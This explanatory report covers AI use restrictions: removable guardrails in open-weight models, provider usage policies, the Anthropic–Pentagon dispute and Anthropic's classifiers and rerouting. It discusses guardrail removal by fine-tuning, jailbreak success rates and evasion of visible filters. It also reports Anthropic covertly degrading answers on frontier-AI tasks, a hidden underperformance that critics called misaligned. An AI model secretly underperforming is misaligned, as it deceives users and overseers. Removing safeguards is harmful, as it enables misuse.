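# Use restrictions on closed AI models and removable guardrails in open-weight models

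## Closed models, open weights and where guardrails sit

Use restrictions on AI models are the contractual and technical limits that developers put on what other people may do with their systems. The technical limits, known as guardrails, include any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, for instance with a weapon or a break-in. How effective either kind is depends largely on where the model runs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models on servers that they or their licensed partners control, and customers send requests over the internet. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish many of their models as files that anyone may download, and some American companies, including Amazon, now do the same. Anthropic binds its customers by contract, applies filters and can cut off their access, while someone who has downloaded a Moonshot model faces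 far fewer restrictions and can alter the guardrails that remain.

### Weights and degrees of openness

A modern language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. To train the model, a developer repeatedly feeds in text, measures how badly the model predicts it and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Further training on examples of good answers turns the model into an assistant. Everything the model has learned, from Portuguese grammar to a tendency to decline certain requests, is in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

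The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a study of what people need to use a released system, points out that fine-tuning takes little data and computing power compared with the original training.

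A closed model's weights stay with its developer or licensed hosts, and everyone else can only send it requests. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this irreversibility as one of the defining features of the risk. This is of some interest because Z.ai, which wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, itself publishes the open-weight GLM models.

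People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Open source in the full sense also includes the training data and training code, so that others can study how the model was made and reproduce it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, puts Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia in this category. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi are only open-weight, and NVIDIA's Nemotron is in between because NVIDIA publishes much of its data but not all. Almost no prominent models meet the strict standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which comes with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Usage still varies. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls a model "fully open" based only on whether the Initiative has approved its licence.

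The distinction matters less for guardrails, because running or altering a model requires only the weights. The data and code mainly help researchers work out why the model behaves as it does.

### The layers of restriction

A company that runs a closed model can restrict how people use it in five main ways, and only one of them, refusal training, is inside the model.

| Layer | How it restricts use | What it depends on |
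|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Training teaches the model to decline certain requests | The weights alone |
| Real-time classifiers | Separate systems check requests or answers as they pass, and can block or reroute them | Control of the path between user and model |
| Account monitoring | The provider records use, limits its rate and looks for patterns of abuse | Accounts, and sight of the traffic |
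| Usage policy or licence | Contract terms set out what customers and their users may do | Some way of noticing a breach and acting on it |
| Withdrawal of access | The provider suspends an account or retires a model | Control of the machines that run the model |

Government testing shows that system-level safeguards can be separated from closed models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with American closed models on hacking tasks. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The versions sold to the public have those safeguards on.

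Providers stack the layers because any one of them can fail. According to the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past a model's safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Providers also have more reason for caution than before. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

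### One request, hosted and downloaded

Suppose someone gives a model a program's source code and asks it to test the code for security flaws. The request is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The program's maintainer and an intruder may word the request identically, but the maintainer needs the answer to repair the program, while the intruder can use it to break in.

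Before using a hosted closed model, a customer must open an account and accept a usage policy, which may allow tests on the customer's own software but forbid them on someone else's. The provider may also refuse applicants based on age or country. Each request carries a key that ties it to the account, and the provider's server logs the request and counts it against a limit. A classifier checks the text in real time and lets it through, blocks it or sends it to a different model.

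The request then reaches the model, which may look for the flaws, describe them without writing code that exploits them, or refuse, depending on its refusal training. A classifier can also check the answer before the user receives it. The provider still has a record of the request afterwards. One request of this kind means little, but if the same account asks about the software of forty companies in a night, the provider can see the pattern and suspend the account, which disables its key.

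Refusal training and classifiers work from the text of a request, which is poor evidence of who is asking. The account is better evidence because it comes with a payment record and perhaps months of earlier use. Providers therefore have to rely heavily on the outer layers to sort dual-use requests. Those layers also compensate for some weaknesses in the inner ones. For example, several closed providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Solaiman and colleagues note that it can override a model's guardrails even when the customer means no harm. The provider still holds the weights, however, and can cut the customer off.

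If the same person downloads an open-weight model, perhaps after clicking to accept a licence, and disconnects the computer from the internet, the model runs entirely on that computer. No classifier screens the requests or answers unless the user installs one. The developer receives no log of the requests and has no account to suspend. Deleting the model from the download site stops new downloads from that site but does not affect this copy. The developer also cannot force a fix. A provider can correct a flaw in a hosted model for every customer at once, but the owner of a downloaded copy has to choose to install the new version.

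The licence still applies, but it is often hard to enforce. In Lambert's grouping of common licences, MIT and Apache, which cover many DeepSeek and Qwen models, let people use, modify and sell a model almost freely. Llama and MiniMax M3 come with acceptable-use rules, and the terms of Google's Gemma 1 to 3 also allow Google to restrict use remotely. Courts have tested little of this. Google could not exercise that right on a disconnected machine, and a developer who cannot observe a breach will rarely be able to sue over it.

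The remaining guardrail is refusal training, which comes with the download because it is part of the weights. Tse and colleagues describe safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release, though this is slightly too strong by their own account. They also recommend keeping hazardous material out of the training data, and a model that never learned something still does not know it after the download. But if a model does know how to find flaws, refusal training is the only safeguard left, and users can change it by altering the weights. Those without the skill to do this can look for a copy that someone else has already altered.

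Some models have only weak guardrails to remove. In the July tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits (working attacks on a flaw) or from carrying out offensive operations on a simulated network.

Anyone with a personal computer can run a small open-weight model privately, but the largest models need hardware that only organisations with money can afford. Solaiman and colleagues calculated the hardware needed to run two of the best open-weight models of early 2025. Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors, even in compressed form, at an upfront cost of about $200,000. DeepSeek v3 needed eight of the larger H200s, at about $256,000 before the cost of servers. By contrast, a model with eight billion weights ran on a personal computer. Tse and colleagues accordingly expect misuse of the very largest open-weight models to come mainly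 from well-resourced actors, though they add that such actors can remove a model's guardrails and publish the result for everyone else.

### When a company hosts an open-weight model

Most people who lack the hardware rent it or buy access from a firm that has it, and this can restore some of the missing layers. In managed hosting, a company runs an open-weight model for customers and sits between user and model, as a closed provider does. It can require accounts, limit rates, screen requests with a classifier, write its own usage policy and suspend people who break it. The request to test a program for flaws could then face every layer it would have faced at Anthropic or OpenAI.

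Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so for up to eleven days it too could have withdrawn the model or tightened its filters.

However, the host decides whether to restore the layers, and the original developer has little say beyond the licence. A customer turned away by one host can try another or download the model. Renting bare machines from a cloud company and installing the model on them falls between managed hosting and running it on one's own hardware. The cloud company knows who holds the account and can close it, but need not check what the customer asks the model. Managed hosting's controls therefore apply only to people who stay with that host, who may be most ordinary users but are unlikely to include a determined attacker.

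### How far open-weight models lag

Restrictions at the closed companies can keep a new capability out of general reach only for roughly as long as downloadable models lag behind closed ones. If that lag were years, the safeguards missing from downloadable models would matter only for old capabilities.

On 3 December 2026 the leading closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, and Amazon's Ergo was the strongest American one with 323. These scores come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses the index because it puts models from different years on one scale.

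Raschka converted the gap in points into time by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and so 93 days before 3 December. Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, was 177 days behind. The two figures for Kimi differ because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, which reduces it.

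Open models' lag behind closed ones at release has not shrunk steadily since Meta's Llama 2 in mid-2023, which SemiAnalysis counts as the first open model to approach the frontier. By Raschka's method, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 this July.

The gap between open-weight and closed models shifts from day to day, so the research group Epoch AI averages it. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available, as scored on an index that combines many benchmarks, and calculated how long it had been since the best closed model was statistically no better. The gap averaged four months, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled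 versions of the data. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average rose to six months.

Other yardsticks give other answers:

- **Length of task.** Mozilla fitted trends to data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. Open models came out about 4.4 months behind.
- **Government benchmark suites.** CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. In a later assessment, CAISI (2026) found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of the previous December, a lag of six months.
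- **Hacking skills alone.** UK AISI measured four to seven months for GLM-5.2, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached the figure in the title for its successor, GLM-5.3.

Much of the spread probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used seventeen benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Epoch AI plausibly suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to the public tests. If so, the longer estimates are the better guide to unfamiliar work, and the three-month estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro probably understates how far behind it is. All these figures also count from the day a closed model was publicly released. Closed companies sometimes hold their strongest models back, so the gap between the best downloadable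 model and the best model in existence is larger than any of these estimates, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

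## What providers' usage policies forbid and require

During the months when only closed models have an ability, anyone who wants to build on it must accept a provider's usage policy. Much of what these policies forbid is already illegal. They matter most to developers of lawful products, such as apps that write erotic fiction or give tax advice, because one provider may allow a product that another forbids.

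The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024 and is by far the shortest of the three.

### Whom Anthropic's policy binds

Anthropic applies its usage policy to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use the Claude app, developers who pay for direct access, companies that buy Claude through a cloud provider or authorised reseller, and end users of other products that include Claude. A hospital that buys Claude through its cloud provider therefore has the same duties under the policy as one that buys it directly from Anthropic.

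End users are harder to bind. Someone chatting with an airline's assistant may not know that Claude produces the answers, and has probably never seen Anthropic's terms. One solution is to hold the company that runs the app responsible. OpenAI's May 2025 contract for business customers makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through the customer's own app. If a user breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and can suspend it directly if the customer is slow to act. It can also suspend a customer that breaks the agreement. A developer with many users therefore needs its own terms and monitoring.

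Anthropic can also now act against customers when it only suspects a violation, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Under the previous policy, from September 2025, it could suspend them if it learned of one. Its responses range from a warning to termination. Anthropic's real-time filters also stop some legitimate work, so a blocked request does not necessarily break the policy.

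### Bans that apply to every customer

The policy begins with fifteen sections of bans that apply to all users and purposes. They cover illegal activity, critical infrastructure, computer intrusion, weapons, violence and hatred, privacy, child safety, cruelty and self-harm, disinformation, deceptive campaigns, elections, surveillance and criminal justice, fraud, abuse of Anthropic's platform, and sexually explicit content.

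Several of these restrictions go well beyond the law. A licensed manufacturer may legally design a rifle, but Anthropic forbids it to use Claude to do so. The manufacturer could still use Claude for its payroll, because no industry is entirely off limits. Police forces may use Claude for legal research but not to suggest whom to investigate or arrest. The ban on tracking people without their consent has no exception for officers with a warrant.

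In its November revision, Anthropic banned networks of fake websites meant to influence the answers of search engines and AI systems, as well as sustained and needless cruelty towards its own models. According to Rijo, it also dropped a ban on using personal data to target individual voters and stopped counting automated news writing as a high-risk use.

### Conditions for high-risk uses

Anthropic mostly allows businesses to use Claude for advice and decisions that can seriously affect someone's life, but sets conditions. These apply in eleven areas: legal matters, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status, which includes immigration and the outcome of civil cases. A qualified person must review Claude's recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it, and must have the authority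 to change it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The business must also tell the person affected that it used AI, but doesn't have to name Claude.

General information needs no review, so a website may use Claude to explain how a drug works, but it needs a reviewer before it gives a visitor Claude's advice on what dose to take. Anthropic also exempts some decisions that are entirely in the affected person's favour, where the law allows it. An insurer can let Claude approve and pay a claim without review, but someone has to review a refusal or a partial payment.

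Anthropic requires the review to be meaningful but sets no minimum time or maximum workload. A recruiter who approves four hundred rejections in an afternoon probably breaks this rule, but Anthropic would struggle to find out because the customer does the review itself, after Claude has answered.

Separate conditions apply when Claude controls equipment that could hurt someone, such as a vehicle, an industrial press or an infusion pump, without a person approving each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the equipment must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The equipment or an independent controller must enforce the limits on speed, force or dose, so that a wrong or manipulated output cannot exceed them.

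The remaining guidelines are less demanding. A public-facing chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Products for people under 18 must follow extra guidelines and the law. Customers who use agents (systems that carry out tasks through browsers and other tools) are responsible for whatever the agents do. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a list of examples that predates the November text, prohibits agents that manipulate online polls, spam emergency services or report social media accounts in bulk.

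### Where OpenAI and Google differ

Google's general policy does not mention training other models, but the 2025 version of its separate contract for developers, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, did.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans design, production and operation, including targeting software | Bans development, procurement and use, but can approve exceptions | Has no separate clause; bans on violence, terrorism and illegal acts apply |
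| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without consent, including in police investigations | Bans unauthorised monitoring and profiling; police and intelligence agencies need approval | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent |
| Sexual content | Bans all explicit content | Bans sexual violence, non-consensual imagery and sexual content about minors, but not adult material in general | Bans explicit content, with possible exceptions such as art or education |
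| Medical, legal and financial advice | Requires qualified review and disclosure | Requires a licensed professional's involvement if the advice needs a licence | Bans misleading claims of expertise, and harmful automated decisions without human supervision |
| Political work | Allows campaigning but bans deception | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Allows campaigning but bans deception |
| Training on outputs | Bans it for any model without prior authorisation | Bans it for models meant as substitutes for OpenAI's | Google's developer terms ban developing competing models |

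Anthropic has loosened its restrictions on political campaigning. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's Stanford survey of thirty developers' policies in 2024, found that OpenAI and Anthropic both banned campaigning and Google did not. Anthropic now lets a campaign use Claude to write a different letter to each voter as long as the letters are honest, whereas OpenAI's wording appears to prohibit even a truthful leaflet. OpenAI's rule is cruder but easier to apply, because Anthropic's requires someone to decide whether a political claim is misleading.

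OpenAI is more flexible than Anthropic about surveillance. It bans some practices outright, including real-time biometric identification in public places and predicting crime from a person's traits alone, but a police force can apply for approval of other uses. In early 2022 OpenAI reviewed customers' applications before launch, but by that November it had stopped requiring developers even to register them and relied on monitoring instead. It now requires prior approval again for national security and police work, and for services that give third parties direct access to its models.

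Google's general policy looks permissive, partly because the company may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or wherever the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Its developer terms are stricter. Google did not allow developers to use the Gemini API, its paid service for connecting software to its models, in apps aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. A homework helper for fourteen-year-olds would break that rule, but Anthropic would allow it under its extra guidelines for minors. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a 2026 summary, also lists clinical use among Google's prohibitions.

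### Five products tested against the policies

Anthropic allows security-testing tools under certain conditions. Its policy's section on computer systems bans finding or exploiting flaws without the owner's authorisation, but exempts work on one's own systems, with the owner's permission, or within a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws. The tool's customers count as end users, so they need permission too. Filters may still block some requests unless the developer has verified access. However, the exemption covers only that section. Simulated phishing emails are a standard part of security tests, and Anthropic also bans phishing in its section on fraud, which has no exemption for authorised tests. An employer that consents to a test isn't really being defrauded, but a cautious developer would ask Anthropic first. OpenAI bans breaching "another's system",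 which an invited tester does not obviously do, and Google bans content that facilitates phishing or malware, subject only to its general exceptions.

The tax adviser would also have to meet conditions. Anthropic's finance category explicitly includes telling individuals what to report, deduct or claim, and preparing returns for them to file. A qualified person would have to check each piece of advice before the client received it, which removes much of the saving from automation. A tool that only explained the tax rules or applied a fixed formula would need no reviewer. OpenAI requires a licensed professional only if local law requires a licence for the advice. It also bans automated high-stakes submissions in financial matters without human review, so the app should not file returns by itself. Google's rules are the lightest here, and the developer would mainly have to avoid passing the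 software off as an accountant.

Anthropic forbids the erotic fiction app. Its section on sexually explicit content bans depictions of sex acts and makes no exception for literature, so on a literal reading a novelist could not use Claude to draft a sex scene. Google bans explicit content made for sexual gratification, which fits the app, although the developer could argue for an artistic exception. OpenAI's usage policies could allow the app if it keeps minors out of both the stories and the audience and avoids sexual violence. The model may still refuse to write some of the stories, because a usage policy restricts customers and does not oblige the model to comply.

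Targeting software for drones violates two rules in Anthropic's weapons section, which bans both targeting software and the arming of drones. OpenAI also forbids it under its ban on developing and using weapons, unless OpenAI grants an exception. For a lawful defence contractor, the main obstacle in Google's policy would be the ban on content that facilitates violence, but Google does not specify in the policy whether that ban covers military equipment.

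The last product is a distilled model, meaning a small model trained on a closed model's answers. Anthropic forbids distillation without prior authorisation, whatever the model's size or purpose. A firm that had Claude label customer emails and then trained a simple sorting program on the labels would need permission.

Whether OpenAI lets customers use its outputs to train a model depends on the model's purpose. It forbids using them to develop a general-purpose assistant meant to replace ChatGPT. The ban covers outputs used as training examples, tasks, scores, rankings or corrections, even when another company does the training. The email sorter is acceptable because the 2025 business contract has a "Permitted Exception" for models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer does not distribute or sell them. OpenAI also lets customers use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI models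 through its service. Google's ban on competing models presumably does not cover the email sorter either.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Governments can negotiate different terms. Anthropic's policy allows it to tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. OpenAI also grants exceptions to national security partners, but still bans mass domestic surveillance and requires human judgement over the use of force.

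Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, disagreed over how far such an exception should go. The Department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

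According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

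The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that President Trump and Hegseth also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the Department gave its staff at most 180 days to remove Claude.

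Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the results conflict:

- **San Francisco.** In August Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found it to be unlawful retaliation. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.
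- **Washington.** On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger operations, and cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but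 Lin's ruling prevents the wider boycott.

The government's supporters object to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department argues that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, not to a technology company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that the Department cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic responds, according to Reuters, that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

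Thayer's argument is a good reason to buy from another company but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a security threat, particularly because the Department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic raised this contradiction in court. "Any lawful use" language also would not have fully addressed the appeals court's concern about models shutting down, because changing the contract does not change a model's refusal training.

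### Arguments for and against the terms

Providers want usage policies partly to limit their own liability. Klyman observed in 2024 that model developers were using them to protect themselves from legal claims over misuse. Under OpenAI's business contract, if a third party sues over a customer's app, or over a use that breaks the agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the contract's general limit on damages does not apply. This could matter more than any of the bans to a small developer whose tax-advice app gives bad advice.

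The terms also prevent some harm. Criminals will ignore them, but Klyman argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it. Providers can close an account for breaching the terms without having to prove a crime. The requirement for qualified review probably does more good than most of the bans, because it applies to lawful businesses that have customers and reputations to lose.

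The main objection is that private companies are making rules of public importance. Anthropic, not a legislature, decided that campaigns may use Claude to target individual voters. It published the new text on 8 October, and the change took effect five weeks later. OpenAI promised business customers at least thirty days' notice of most changes it considered material, and those who object can leave. Outsiders also know little about enforcement. Klyman reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed in 2023 how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

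Published policies can also mislead readers about how customers use the models. Klyman warned that companies in restricted industries might negotiate private contracts, so that regulators and the public would wrongly assume the published bans applied to those companies. Anthropic's military work is an example. Readers can at least learn from the clause on government contracts that exceptions exist, but not which governments have them or what they allow.

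Vague wording makes this worse, especially now that Anthropic can act on suspicion. Anthropic bans "conspiratorial narratives" about a group or person without defining them, and OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" without specifying whether this covers tests of its own models or of other people's systems. OpenAI does let users appeal if they think it has made a mistake. Vague rules also discourage outside researchers who look for flaws in models. None of the seven major developers in a study that Klyman cites had a comprehensive exemption for research, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one. Anthropic still requires prior authorisation for any attempt to bypass its guardrails.

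The bans on training other models leave providers most open to accusations of self-interest. OpenAI justifies its ban on safety grounds, because a model trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models can acquire their capabilities without their safeguards. That risk is real, but the ban does not match it closely. It covers a harmless general chatbot that might take customers from ChatGPT, while a specialised model with dangerous skills could fall outside it if nobody would use that model as a substitute for OpenAI's products. A rule designed purely for safety would depend on what the new model could do, whether or not it competed with OpenAI.

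## How closed providers filter requests, and what the errors cost

Unlike usage policies, real-time classifiers can block harmful responses before anyone receives them, but they also block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters it called stricter than ideal, and has since published many details about how they work and the errors they make.

### From text to decision

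A classifier is typically a smaller AI model that runs alongside the main one. Its developer trains it on examples of what to catch and what to let through. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company wrote rules that separate guarded biology topics from permitted ones, asked experts to comment on the rules, produced training examples from them and trained the classifier on those examples.

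On the Fable models, the classifier checks everything the main model reads, including files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A web page about malware that the model opens during a search can therefore trigger a block, even if the customer typed nothing suspicious. A classifier can also cut off an answer halfway.

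The classifier gives this text a score that roughly estimates how likely it is to involve a guarded topic. The provider chooses a threshold, and the system acts on anything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also more innocent ones. Some innocent requests score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold can catch every harmful request without also catching some innocent ones.

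Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company calls these requests a "safety margin" and says it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's guardrails, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only these probably harmless requests.

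For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
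| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; most blocks are errors |

A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, falls in the second row. Fable 5 was meant to refuse such testers' requests even when they had written permission, because the classifier could not verify that permission.

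### What follows a flag

Providers usually need more evidence than one request provides before they warn or suspend a user, so when they flag a request, their immediate choice is to block it or reroute it to a weaker model.

In Anthropic's own apps, most flagged Fable requests go to a model from the company's less capable Opus series. The app notifies the customer and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the customer switches back. The flagged request remains in the conversation, so it can trigger the filter again after the switch. Customers who would rather rephrase their question can turn off rerouting, and a flag then pauses the conversation instead. Neither model answers attempts to extract Fable's private reasoning.

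Developers who connect their software directly to Fable must set up the switch to Opus themselves. Otherwise, their software receives a refusal with a category such as "cyber". Anthropic warned in its guide for developers that even with the switch set up, the software can receive a refusal if Opus is overloaded.

Rerouting makes an error much less harmful to the customer, who still gets an answer from a good model. This also lets the provider set a lower threshold than customers would otherwise tolerate. However, the arrangement is only as safe as the fallback model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, the September version, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

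Some errors also cost the customer money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation or AI-development classifier stops before the model has produced anything. It says it does this because charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the filters and because false positives are rarest in these categories. It does not charge for hacking-related blocks at that stage, which implies that the hacking filter is wrong more often.

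### The hidden limits on Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted partners, had some safeguards lifted. Fable 5, for everyone else, had the same weights and new classifiers that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected distillation attempts, to Claude Opus 4.8. The customer saw a notice when this happened.

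Anthropic said in its launch post that it filtered hacking requests because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, which could make attacks easier and cheaper. For biology, it had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. Mythos-class models had beaten specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill that is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus for the time being.

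Anthropic disclosed a further restriction only in the system card, the document of test results and safeguards it publishes with each major model. The restriction covered requests for help building frontier language models, such as setting up the software for the first stage of training, connecting many processors to train one model, or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduced the original passage the next day. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the customer. The methods it listed were changing the customer's prompt, shifting the model's internal activity, and applying a small amount of extra fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

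The revised *System Card* (2026) from Anthropic still gives the reasons for restricting this work. The company feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe the risk was. A technical limit would also constrain the developers most willing to break Anthropic's contractual ban on building competing models.

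Researchers objected within hours. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to openly filter requests about hacking and biology, even if the filters were frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI", and wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research, as it had for the other topics.

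Others suspected a commercial motive. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, as writing that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the limits would also hold back people building AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

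Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that a leading company that wanted to slow AI's progress should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, because the frontier would then stay where it was. He said Anthropic was doing the opposite, which would advance the frontier and widen its own lead. His argument is strong if the goal is to slow the leader down, but Anthropic's stated worry was about developers with weaker safeguards, and Howard's proposal would help them too. The filter was still a poor answer to that worry, because it could detect a question about training infrastructure but not how careful the developer was.

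Anthropic changed its policy on 10 June, so that flagged requests about frontier development would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like other flagged requests. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic explained that customers can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden filter can be narrower, and had allowed the company to launch quickly with very few false positives. A spokesperson said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* that a visible filter has to be broader and wrongly flags more requests.

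Secrecy makes a filter harder to evade, because someone who can see every block can keep rewording a request until one gets through. But it also hides the filter's errors. A researcher who received a deliberately weakened answer would have had no reason to report it, and might have abandoned a good idea because the model's version of it failed. Outsiders could not have checked whether false positives were as rare as Anthropic believed. The visible filter may well be wrong more often, but customers can find out when it makes a mistake.

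Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether, and Lambert wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

The restriction still applies in visible form to Fable 5.2, the current model, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic says it covers a narrow set of tasks, including distributed training, chip design and low-level software for certain unusual chips. Requests for these tasks go to Opus 5, along with biology and chemistry requests, while offensive hacking requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has looser filters of its own. Anthropic says it may still send requests for exploits or penetration tests to Opus 4.8, but customers can use it to scan source code for flaws, and it does not switch models for biology questions.

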